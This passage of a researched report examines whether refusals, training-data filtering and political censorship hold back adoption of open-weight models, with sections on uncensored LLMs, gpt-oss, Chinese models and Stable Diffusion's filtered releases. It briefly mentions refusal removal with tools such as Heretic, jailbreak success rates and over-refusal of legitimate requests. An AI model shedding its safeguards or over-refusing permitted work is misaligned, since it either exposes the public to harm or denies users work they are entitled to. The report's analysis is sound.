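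Research and one-off copying probably account for many fewer downloads. Sokhansanj tested 20 models, and Lin and colleagues tested 84. If each of the 8,164 copies that 10a Labs found required one download of the original, copying would add about 8,000 downloads to a total in the millions. Repeated automatic downloads distort the total more.

People may also want an uncensored model for reasons other than its lack of refusals. Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization* reported 552,026 downloads for a modified Qwen3.6-27B in July 2026. Its maker had removed the refusals with Heretic but also advertised strong reasoning on modest hardware, so some users may have chosen it for the reasoning without caring about refusals.

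The Hub's counts exclude downloads from other sources, such as Ollama's own library of models. Ollama reported that a set of abliterated Qwen3.5 models in its library had 135,700 downloads by May 2026.

The makers' descriptions give some idea of what users want. Lin and colleagues searched them for words related to particular uses and found that 44% of the uncensored models were described as offering unrestricted content in general. About 30% of the descriptions mentioned erotic or other adult role-play, 20% mentioned adult storytelling, and fewer than 4% mentioned attacking computer systems, with some models falling into several categories. This fits Hartford's argument that many people want uncensored models for fiction and sex rather than for crime, though a general-purpose model can help with crime whatever its description.

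Applications are better evidence of use than downloads, because someone has to build them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), an average of seven each, so most were probably personal projects with few users.

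10a Labs classified 25% of these applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues judged only 14 of 229 GitHub applications (6%) malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling, and considered most of the rest harmless. Two security specialists read those 229 projects, whereas 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier without human checks. But 10a Labs searched for kinds of application as well as model names, which may have turned up more hacking tools. The true share of malicious applications is uncertain, and neither figure measures the share of users with harmful aims.

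Dolphin, Hartford's family of uncensored models, was the most common choice, powering 30% of the 1,643 applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's availability in Ollama's library and secondarily to its many versions. Models from another producer, huihui-ai, appeared in far fewer applications but had more than a third of all the stars. Convenience seems to matter a great deal, as it does with ordinary models, and the most widely used uncensored model isn't necessarily the one with the fewest refusals.

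Some companies sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai, a service that offers 144 AI models, paid Hartford to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and reports that the model refuses 2.2% of requests. Other people uploaded 73 compressed copies to the Hub, and 77 projects on GitHub used either this model or Venice.ai's programming interface. Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its main uncensored model and $0.50 for one intended for role-play. A company that commissions a model and charges for it presumably expects steady demand.

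Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 websites used uncensored open-weight models, and 37 of them offered adult role-play. One of these, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Its more expensive plans included GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, neither of which is an uncensored model. Most of the 52 websites (71%) also offered closed models or models with safeguards.

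## Whether developers choose base models for being less restricted

Counts of uncensored versions don't include people who avoid a model family altogether because its official releases refuse too much. If there are many such people, families with strict official releases should have fewer users than equally good families with less strict ones.

### Seven families compared

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, tests how models handle requests for contentious writing, such as political satire or moral arguments. Another model rates each answer as complete, evasive or a refusal. By 2026 the project had 569,000 answers from 269 models, and the rating model had marked about 64% of the answers complete.

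The table gives SpeechMap scores for four families, including a gpt-oss score that VentureBeat reported in August 2025. The DeepSeek and GLM results come from tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Llama results come from Campbell and colleagues' study of cybersecurity requests. The token counts come from *State of AI*, and the download counts come from Lambert and Brand, who list the ten most downloaded models in each size class.

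| Family | How restricted its official releases are | OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 | Its most downloaded model on the lists, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (US models: 8%) | 14.37 trillion | R1, 24.8 million |
| Qwen | Two Qwen3.5 models completed 80% and 81% of SpeechMap's requests | 5.59 trillion | Qwen3-VL-2B, 206.8 million |
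| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6% of legitimate security requests | 3.96 trillion | Llama 3.1 8B, 152.4 million |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 completed 98% of SpeechMap's requests | 2.92 trillion | Mistral 7B, 58.7 million |
| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b completed under 40% of SpeechMap's requests | 1.65 trillion | gpt-oss-20b, 68.3 million |
| GLM | GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but no exploit-writing tasks | 1.18 trillion | GLM-5, 7.9 million |
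| Gemma | Gemma 3 27B completed 75% of SpeechMap's requests | 0.82 trillion | Gemma 3 1B, 36.5 million |

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals.

Less restricted models aren't consistently more widely adopted. Mistral has the highest SpeechMap score but about half as many tokens as Qwen. The strictest family, gpt-oss, has twice as many tokens as Gemma, and its most downloaded model has more downloads than Mistral's. DeepSeek best fits the view that safety features hold back adoption, since it has weak safeguards and by far the most tokens. But its R1 model is too large for most people to run themselves and has far fewer downloads than small Qwen and Llama models.

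SpeechMap also ranks developers for permissiveness by the average score of their recent releases, including closed models. In 2026, Mistral was at the top, while Alibaba, which develops the most downloaded open model family, was near the bottom in 19th place, one above Anthropic. The two Qwen3.5 models in the table did well, so other recent Alibaba models must have scored much lower.

Many other differences between the families could hide an effect of safety features, or create the appearance of one:

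- **Size:** Qwen's lead in downloads comes largely from small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from Mistral, OpenAI, Nvidia and three Chinese developers combined.
- **Capability and price:** Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, attributes the spread of Chinese models to low prices and openness, and a cheap model that also performs well will attract users whatever it refuses.
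- **Licence:** gpt-oss has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, whereas the Llama and Gemma licences put off some IT departments.
- **Date:** gpt-oss was available for under four of the 13 months that the token counts cover. Mistral Large 3, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2 came out after that period, so their scores describe their developers' later policies.
- **Origin:** Some Western companies refuse to use any Chinese model.

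Seven families are far too few to separate the effects of so many differences.

The restriction scores are rough as well. When SpeechMap changed its judge from GPT-4o to a Grok model, Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 83% to 75% on the same answers. Scores also vary within a model family, so a single score for Gemma depends on which model one picks. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 completed only 59% of requests. SpeechMap also doesn't test requests for help with weapons, which a model may refuse even if it writes harsh satire.

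### gpt-oss, a strict family that spread quickly

OpenAI did more safety work on gpt-oss than most developers do for an open release. According to the model card, OpenAI used filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the training data, especially on biological threats. It also retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to check that an attacker who did the same could not push the model past OpenAI's threshold for high risk. The released version refuses both dangerous and contentious requests. It scores 99.3 out of 100 for safety on JBB-Behaviors, a set of harmful requests, compared with 72.4 for a large Qwen3 model and 71.5 for DeepSeek's R1-0528, according to results collected by Wizwand.

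If safety features were a severe handicap, gpt-oss should have failed, and many early users expected it to. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes several complaints about the guardrails. One user entered the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise" and couldn't get the model to identify the song. Mowshowitz doubted that the models would be used for much except training Chinese ones. VentureBeat quoted a co-founder of the rival developer Nous Research, who called the release "a legitimate nothing burger", and a DeepSeek enthusiast, who predicted that no good models would be derived from gpt-oss.

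Besides refusals, users complained that the gpt-oss models knew little outside science, mathematics and coding, and inserted equations into poems. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, one of them scored 6.7%, while Gemma and Mistral models of comparable size scored between 10% and 12%, according to a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz. Some users guessed that OpenAI had trained the models mainly on text written by other models, to avoid copyrighted or unsafe material. If they were right, this caution may have put off some users by making the models less knowledgeable, apart from any effect of refusals.

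Predictions that the two gpt-oss models would fail were wrong. Within days, gpt-oss-20b had two million downloads, and Hugging Face reported that the two models were ahead of R1's downloads at the same point after its launch. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes them as the only models from a new provider in the second half of 2025 to show early signs of shifting the overall balance of downloads.

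To adjust for size and age, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads since release by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. A score of 1 means a model is keeping pace with the top ten.

| Model | Score after 7 days | Latest score reported |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.2 | 20.3 (180 days) |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 17.0 | 11.0 (60 days) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 7.4 | 6.7 (60 days) |
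| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.2 | 0.8 (90 days) |

By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as the next model in its size class. The smaller gpt-oss-20b also led its size class, with nearly twice as many downloads as the runner-up.

People also used the models after downloading them, or at least paid others to run them. Between its release and the end of November 2025, gpt-oss served 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, or about 430 billion a month. Qwen averaged about the same over the full 13 months, Llama about 300 billion and Mistral about 220 billion. These averages somewhat favor gpt-oss, because OpenRouter's traffic was growing and gpt-oss was there only for the busier months. Its later share is less clear. In January 2026, Chinese models served 72.7% of the tokens that went to the ten most used open models, which leaves at most 27.3% for gpt-oss and any other Western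 models in that group.

Even so, gpt-oss might have done better if it had been less strict, since its other advantages could have made up for its strictness. OpenAI is the best-known name in AI, and its models offered a lot of capability for modest hardware. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025), called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, a common data-centre chip, and gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent that could run on a consumer graphics card. Companies that avoid Chinese models also had few good alternatives.

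The comparison with Kimi K2 Thinking shows how much hardware can matter. CAISI found this Chinese model relatively uncensored in English and better than gpt-oss at software engineering and science. But a month after release, it had less than 5% of the downloads gpt-oss had at the same point. Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, so hardly anyone can run one at home.

Still, the popularity of gpt-oss limits how much strictness can plausibly reduce adoption. If its strictness had halved its adoption, a looser gpt-oss-120b would have had about 76 million downloads by May 2026, more than twelve times as many as any rival of its size. That is possible, but a loss of a tenth or a fifth is much more plausible. This estimate applies to people who wanted gpt-oss for coding and reasoning. It is weak evidence about those who wanted fiction, which gpt-oss wrote badly anyway.

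### Roleplay on OpenRouter

Fiction is a large part of the market. In *State of AI*, researchers from OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz (which had funded work on uncensored models) estimated that roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that went to open models in mid-to-late 2025. Programming came next with 15–20%.

The researchers suggest that open models do well in roleplay because content filters restrict them less. If so, a preference for less restricted models would account for a large part of the use of open models on OpenRouter. But the researchers never saw what anyone wrote. Most of the study relied on metadata alone, such as which model a customer chose, how many tokens it processed and what that cost. To identify topics, OpenRouter ran Google's text classifier on about 0.25% of requests and gave the researchers the resulting categories. These requests came from customers who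 had agreed to this in return for a discount. The data therefore can't show whether a model refused a request, or whether the customer had previously tried a stricter model.

The roleplay category is also broad, covering role-playing games, adult content and other creative dialogue. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of its tokens were for role-playing games, and about 15% were labelled adult. Many of these conversations might never have triggered a refusal. Half of the tokens also does not mean half of the users, because a long roleplay session can use many tokens, especially if the application resends the whole conversation with each message.

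Price could explain much of the same pattern. People who roleplay with a model for hours every day have good reason to look for a cheap one. In the study, roleplay was among the high-volume uses that cost no more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1.94 per million tokens in practice, and DeepSeek V3 cost $0.39. The discount for sharing data may also have attracted price-conscious customers, which would make cheap uses look more common than they are.

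The study's own analysis of prices seems to count against this explanation. Across all models, those priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. But better models tend to cost more, so this comparison understates how much people care about price when choosing between models of similar quality.

Other results also make it hard to attribute the shift of roleplay to open models to content filters alone. Closed models still served 42% of roleplay tokens in late 2025, down from about 70% in May. Closed developers already had content filters in May, so filters can explain the decline only if they became much stricter or if users were slow to find alternatives. Better and cheaper open models are a simpler explanation. DeepSeek and Qwen attracted very different uses despite similar scores on JBB-Behaviors. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming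 made up 40–60% of Qwen's.

Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025, so nearly all the roleplay on open models must have used versions that nobody had deliberately uncensored. This may reflect what hosting companies were willing to offer, but it also suggests that ordinary releases were permissive enough for most roleplay users. A developer might well lose these users if its model refused ordinary fiction, but probably far fewer would care if it refused to help with weapons or hacking.

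### Political censorship in Chinese models

The most successful open models are Chinese, and they often evade questions about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government or repeat its account of them. Western developers don't impose this restriction. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The rate depends heavily on the language of the question.

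| Model | Agreement with government narratives in English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% |
| American models in the same test | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, in a later and larger test | 7% | 26% |

The figures for DeepSeek and the American models come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The Kimi figures come from CAISI, which warns that scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

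This censorship didn't stop the models from spreading. Downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and Chinese models as a group overtook American ones that summer.

In some ways the censorship resembles refusal training. Developers build it into the weights, so it remains when someone runs a downloaded copy privately, and it makes the model less useful on certain subjects. But it is meant to protect a government from criticism rather than to prevent harm to users or the public. It can also be harder to notice than a refusal, because a slanted answer looks like any other answer.

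Chinese models' political restrictions have done little to hold back their adoption, probably mainly because few users outside China run into them. In the Interconnects post on Chinese models, Lambert asks how many companies would care about a model's answers on Chinese topics. He notes that these models are often more permissive than American ones on other subjects. The Western companies that did avoid them worried more about the influence of Chinese values than about refusals. American models have political limits too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that many major models may be spreading some governments' restrictions on political criticism to the products built on them.

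The adoption of Chinese models despite their censorship is therefore good evidence that users tolerate restrictions on subjects they rarely ask about. Likewise, removing material on biological weapons from the training data should drive away few people, apart from biologists who need related knowledge. The example doesn't show that users would tolerate over-refusal, which affects ordinary work in any language.

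### What a fair comparison would need

A developer could isolate the effect of safety training on adoption by training two versions of the same base model, one with safety training and one without. It would publish both on the same day, with the same licence and price and equally plain names. Differences in downloads, derivatives and hosted use would then reflect the safety training. A hosting company could run a stronger test by randomly assigning new customers to one version and comparing how many stayed. Few developers would want to publish the unrestricted version, but they could instead compare two versions that both refuse dangerous requests and differ in how often they refuse harmless ones.

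No published study seems to have done this. The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are similar enough to compare, but they are small research models, so their downloads would reflect researchers' interests more than the market's.

Modified versions of DeepSeek's R1 come fairly close to a test of whether developers choose models for being less restricted. In early 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, which it had retrained to answer questions about China, and Microsoft released its own version. Both kept R1's size and most of its abilities. In SpeechMap's tests, reported by Interconnects, neither was much more permissive than R1 on American politics, and Microsoft's refused outright more often than any other model based on DeepSeek V3. Neither is among the ten most downloaded models of that size in Lambert and Brand's list, where the tenth has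 3.8 million downloads and R1 has 24.8 million. However, the list may leave out modified versions, and R1 had the advantages of coming first and being famous.

Successive releases from one developer offer another rough comparison. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds and said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, as Baptista and Chen reported. Its predecessor GLM-5.2 was a mixed case. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the official release refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but worked through all ten tasks that involved building software exploits. (This makes it more plausible that Hugging Face's security team could use the official version after its break-in.)

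A week after its release in September, GLM-5.3 scored 3.4 on Lambert and Brand's measure, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. GLM-5, from earlier in the year, had scored 5.9 at the same age. The handicap view predicts such a drop, but other changes could easily have caused it. GLM-5.3 came with its own licence, and nine days earlier Z.ai had released a sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. Flash scored 4.9 and may have taken many of the users who would otherwise have chosen GLM-5.3. Lambert and Brand also update the benchmark every quarter, so the two scores may have different baselines.

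A model with a low score can also be heavily used through hosted services. Tencent's Hy4 preview scored 0.06 after a week, with 6,400 downloads, while OpenRouter was processing 1.9 trillion tokens a day with it.

Hosted services have come closer to the ideal experiment, but apparently no one has measured the result. In 2025, xAI's closed model Grok 4 Fast completed about 78% of SpeechMap's requests. After SpeechMap published this, xAI kept the same model but rewrote the standing instructions it adds to every conversation, and the score rose to 94% with reasoning on and 98% with it off. OpenRouter's token counts from before and after the change could show whether customers responded, provided xAI didn't change the price or start a free trial at the same time.

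## What happened when Stable Diffusion filtered its training data

Language model developers rarely release a filtered and an unfiltered version of the same model, but Stable Diffusion's developers did something close to this with their open-weight model, which turns written prompts into pictures. In October 2022, users got a version trained on web images that included pornography, and the next month they got one trained without it. Users couldn't undo the filtering by changing a setting, but they could keep using the older version or retrain the new one.

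| Version | Released | Adult images in the training data | Other important changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Included | Few |
| 2.0 | November 2022 | Removed with a strict filter | New text encoder |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | Removed with a looser filter | More training |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | Main network three times as large |
| 3 | June 2024 | Removed | New licence |

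### How users reacted to each release

Runway, which had helped create Stable Diffusion, released version 1.5. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak, and then withdrew the request. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion opened by julien-c on the Hugging Face Hub, one user guessed that Stability AI had wanted to make it harder to produce pornographic fakes with the model before releasing it. The user predicted that such restrictions would "only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade".

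Stability AI soon tested that prediction. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company removed adult images using a detector from LAION, the nonprofit that had compiled the training data. The detector scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. The model card hosted by Microsoft gives the cut-off as 0.1, so Stability AI also discarded many images that the detector scored as probably harmless.

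Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the aim was to prevent child abuse imagery. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote (quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*). NSFW, or "not safe for work", usually refers to sexual content. A model that can draw both can combine them, so he thought one had to be left out of the training data. Later evidence supports his concern. Partnership on AI (2024) reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to make such imagery in dark-web abuse communities. It attributed the risk partly to training data that mixed explicit images of adults with ordinary images of minors, and partly to abuse images in the data.

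Mostaque didn't expect the filter to stop adults from making pornography. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that users could top as they liked, and pointed out that adding material to a model is much easier than removing it.

Many users were angry anyway. The group behind Unstable Diffusion, a project for making sexual images, planned to raise money for its own unrestricted models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Reddit users who called version 2.0 "heavily censored" and said people had abandoned it because it couldn't produce sexual content. Other users, quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022), found the new version better at interpreting prompts and making coherent photographic images.

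Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the original filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate. It said the filter for version 2.1 still excluded adult content but wrongly rejected fewer harmless images. The final stage of training used a cut-off of 0.98, which removes only images that the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe.

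SDXL, released the following July, became very popular, but version 3 did not. Users found that version 3 drew mangled hands and upside-down bodies, and some blamed the removal of adult images, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. Stability AI wrote in its research paper that it had filtered out explicit content, but it didn't answer 404 Media's questions about the anatomy problems.

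Five days after the launch, Civitai, the main site for sharing Stable Diffusion fine-tunes, temporarily banned version 3 because of its licence. Civitai feared that Stability AI, or a later owner of the rights, could demand fees for fine-tunes or force their removal. It thought the licence might also cover models trained on images that version 3 generated. Civitai then joined two other popular Stable Diffusion projects in a plan to develop openly licensed models.

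### What people built on each version

Kamachee and colleagues provide the most striking evidence that filtering matters. They searched Civitai for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked", and counted the results for each generation of Stable Diffusion. They also counted the fine-tunes that Civitai labelled NSFW and gave the ratio of these to other fine-tunes. Dividing that count by the ratio gives a rough count of the other fine-tunes, shown in the last row.

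| On Civitai | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual content | Over 179,345 | 128 | Over 300,000 |
| NSFW fine-tunes | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| NSFW fine-tunes for each other fine-tune | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other fine-tunes (estimated) | 76,000 | 930 | 28,000 |

The search totals are rough. Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search, and at least one search for version 1 exceeded that limit. The SDXL total is exactly three times the limit, so all three SDXL searches probably exceeded it too. An image that matches two of the search terms can also be counted twice. But neither the limit nor the double counting could explain a gap of more than a thousandfold between version 2 and the others.

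More importantly, these searches measure only one use. Version 2 had about 200 times fewer NSFW fine-tunes than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer fine-tunes of other kinds. If version 2 had failed only because it couldn't make sexual images, people should still have built many other things on it. With version 1's ratio of NSFW to other fine-tunes, version 2 would have had about 460 NSFW fine-tunes instead of 186. That difference is very small compared with the roughly 112,000 fine-tunes by which version 2 trailed version 1 overall.

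Filtering could also have reduced the number of non-sexual fine-tunes, either by making the model worse at drawing people or by driving away hobbyists who made both sexual and non-sexual ones. Their departure would have left fewer add-ons and less advice to attract other users, and this network effect could produce lock-in. The Civitai figures therefore show that hobbyists rejected version 2 almost completely, but they don't show the reason.

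Figures from the Hugging Face Hub suggest that version 2 did much better elsewhere. *Stable Diffusion*, a collection by the Hub user kurilee, showed 1.07 million downloads for version 2.1 in early 2025, compared with 2.6 million for SDXL. A few months later, Hugging Face's *Text-to-Image History* showed these figures:

| Model | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 1.47 million |
| Version 2.0 | 252,000 |
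| SDXL | 3.03 million |
| Version 3.5 Large | 86,200 |

The Hub normally shows downloads for the past month. Neither list includes version 1.5, so version 1 as a whole was more popular than the table shows.

Version 2.1 had about 40% as many downloads as SDXL, while version 2 had about 2% as many fine-tunes on Civitai. Automated downloads probably inflate the download figure. Researchers and companies may also have had little use for sexual images and no reason to publish on Civitai. Either way, counts from Civitai alone greatly exaggerate how far version 2 fell out of use.

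### Who used Civitai

Sexual content makes up an unusually large share of what people post on Civitai. *Civiverse* (2024) analyzed a dataset of 6.5 million images posted there and classed 55% of those from October 2023 as NSFW. By April 2024 the share had risen to 73%, according to figures cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). The site also grew, from about 13,000 new images a day in autumn 2023 to more than 120,000 on one day the following June.

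These are shares of images, not people, and a few enthusiasts can post thousands of pictures. The data also leave out images that users made but didn't post. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cites research showing that NSFW images get more engagement on Civitai, which gives people a reason to post them. Even so, the filter on adult images removed something that a large part of this community wanted.

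Hobbyists in November 2022 may not have wanted the same things. Civitai had only just launched, and its users a year later had chosen the site after version 1's fine-tunes made it a good place to find sexual content. The high share may be partly a result of version 1's success there, as well as a reason for version 2's failure.

### Filtering or the new text encoder

Stability AI also changed the text encoder, which turns the words of a prompt into numbers that guide the picture, when it introduced the filter. Version 1 used an encoder from OpenAI, and version 2 used a new one from LAION. Prompts that people had spent months refining no longer gave the same results, and someone built a tool to convert old prompts for version 2.

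The new encoder also made the model worse at imitating artists. Users had often added "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" (a fantasy illustrator) to their prompts to get a polished picture, and this stopped working. Many assumed that Stability AI had removed artists from the training data. Mostaque denied it, saying that OpenAI's encoder had learned about many artists and celebrities and LAION's had not. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) likewise attributes the loss of artists and celebrities to the encoder, and the loss of sexual content to the filter.

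The encoder may even have discouraged some people who wanted sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues say that early misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly involved fake images of celebrities, and version 2 would have drawn celebrities badly with or without the filter.

The change from version 2.0 to 2.1 comes closer to isolating the filter's effect, because the encoder stayed the same. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands after loosening the filter, which suggests that the strict filter had damaged ordinary pictures of people, though extra training could account for some of the improvement. The Civitai counts for version 2 include both releases, so they indicate that hobbyists didn't return in large numbers after the change. The encoder may have been the main obstacle, the new training may have been too brief to teach the model what the strict filter had removed, or most hobbyists may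 have stopped paying attention to version 2.

### Did SDXL go back to unfiltered data?

Kamachee and colleagues write that Stability AI "appears to have reverted" to training on NSFW content with SDXL after the backlash. If so, the three generations resemble an experiment in which sexual use fell when the company added the filter and rose when it removed it. But the SDXL technical report doesn't say what was in the training data, and Kamachee's team infers the change largely from how people used the model.

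However, 404 Media reports that Justin Maier, Civitai's founder, said SDXL was worse at drawing bodies because Stability AI had filtered adult content out of its training data. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says the company filters the training data of every version it develops by itself, but doesn't name SDXL.

Two studies measured what the models produced. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) used prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate images even when the user hasn't requested them. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 1,334 prompts, many of them openly sexual, with ten images per prompt from each version.

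| Share of images classed as unsafe | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brack and colleagues, sexual category | 29% | 23% | 22% | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, all prompts | 20.9% | Not tested | 14.4% | 11.3% |

SDXL produced the fewest unsafe images of the three versions in the second test, and Wu and colleagues guess that Stability AI had filtered SDXL's training data too. They can't be sure, because a model that follows prompts more closely may also produce less unrequested nudity. But the evidence as a whole makes it more likely than not that the data was filtered.

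If that is right, Stability AI released one filtered model that hobbyists ignored and another that they embraced, including for sexual content. SDXL's users could add what was missing by fine-tuning, as Mostaque had suggested for version 2, and they published 19,015 NSFW fine-tunes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan community that makes fake nude images, found that SDXL was the base for 35.9% of the add-ons members shared, more than any other model. SDXL's much larger network made better pictures, which evidently made retraining worthwhile.

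The test results also show that the first filter had a fairly modest effect on what the model would draw. Between versions 1.5 and 2.0, the sexual category in Brack and colleagues' test fell by about a fifth, while search hits on Civitai fell by more than 99.9%. The two figures measure different things. One of the classifiers used by Brack's team flags some innocent images, which would hide part of the improvement, and neither test measured the quality of explicit pictures. But a filter that left so much nudity in the output is unlikely to explain the near-total drop in search hits by itself.

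### How much to attribute to filtering

Filtering probably explains much of why people who wanted sexual images initially rejected version 2, since many of them gave that reason. It also seems to have driven away some other users by making the model worse at drawing people. The encoder is an equally plausible reason for the rest of the losses, and no available data can separate the two effects. The Hub downloads make it unlikely that filtering drove away most users outside the hobbyist community.

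Version 3 adds little to the case against filtering. Civitai banned it, citing its licence, and the ban is enough to explain why hobbyists there didn't build on it. The filter may have caused the poor anatomy in its images, but nobody outside Stability AI has established that. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found version 3 the safest of the Stable Diffusion models it tested, with 55% of its images classed as safe, compared with an average of 35.5%. That improvement did the public little good while people who wanted unsafe images could still use version 1.5.

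The clearest effect was on Stability AI itself, which relaxed its filter within weeks of the complaints and announced the change with the words "We listened to our users". Under this pressure, the company kept filtering but corrected a filter that had discarded too many harmless pictures. This correction is the image equivalent of reducing over-refusal.

### Video models

Kamachee and colleagues also studied ten families of open-weight video models, each including a model with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on the Hub in October 2025. They searched Civitai and a site that archives its deleted models, then calculated each family's share of the results for sexual and for non-sexual models.

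Alibaba's Wan 2 family had the largest share of both the sexual results (62%) and the non-sexual results (41%). Alibaba says in its technical report that it filtered all of Wan's training data for NSFW content, but gives the subject only one sentence. Genmo's Mochi 1 had 14% of the non-sexual results and under 1% of the sexual ones, although Genmo reported no filtering.

A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore a poor guide to how people use the model. Alibaba may have filtered lightly, or users may have trained Wan further to add what it lacked. Kamachee's team asked all ten developers for details, but only CogVideoX's developers replied, and only briefly. Mochi's figures also show that a model can attract people who use it for non-sexual content without attracting many who use it for sexual content.

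### Does the lesson apply to language models?

A language model developer can filter training data much more narrowly. A strict image filter removed pictures of clothed people along with pictures of naked people because the two have a lot in common. Text about how to make a pathogen more dangerous has much less in common with the emails, stories and computer code that most people want from a language model.

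*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, supports this distinction, since removing text about biological threats didn't lower their models' scores on unrelated tests. A novelist or programmer probably wouldn't notice what the models lack, though a biologist might. Stable Diffusion 2.0, by contrast, lost an ability that ordinary users missed within days.

Knowledge of biological threats also seems harder to restore after filtering than sexual content. Civitai's users fine-tuned SDXL for sexual content thousands of times, and a technique called DreamBooth can teach an image model a new person's face from three to five photographs. O'Brien's filtered models resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, although Rosati and colleagues dispute how reliable that resistance is. A hobbyist is also much less likely to have suitable text about pathogens than a folder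 of pictures.

Demand for the removed material differs even more. Over half of the images on Civitai were NSFW, whereas very few people choose a language model for its knowledge of biological weapons. A narrow filter of this kind should therefore drive away far fewer adopters than Stability AI's filter did. O'Brien's team didn't measure adoption, so this is an inference from how few people want the missing knowledge and from the models' test scores.

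A developer who removed all sexual or violent writing from a language model's training data would be much closer to Stability AI's position. Many people who use open models for roleplay would notice if a model could no longer write a convincing fight or love scene. They could go back to an older model, as Stable Diffusion's users did, or switch to a rival's.

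## Whether users of open models stay with early choices

Many Stable Diffusion users kept the old version when they disliked the new one. But the leading families of open models have changed several times since 2023. That would be unlikely if users generally stayed with their early choices and newcomers followed them. People have kept using the same site to get their models for much longer.

### How model families rose and fell

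The longest record of adoption comes from Longpre and colleagues, who used the Hub's weekly download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Their data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. These models were fewer than half of those then on the Hub but accounted for 97.6% of its downloads.

The team measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, the index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Ten developers with equal shares would give 0.1, and a monopoly would give 1. Squaring gives the largest developers the most weight, so the team also calculated the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all developers, however small.

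In 2021 the index started at around 0.3 to 0.6, depending on whether the team grouped downloads by developer or by country. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads until late 2022. Most of these downloads were of small models that classify text or convert it into numbers for a search engine. After Stable Diffusion came out, image generators of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year. Companies' share of all downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no affiliation rose from 17% to 39%.

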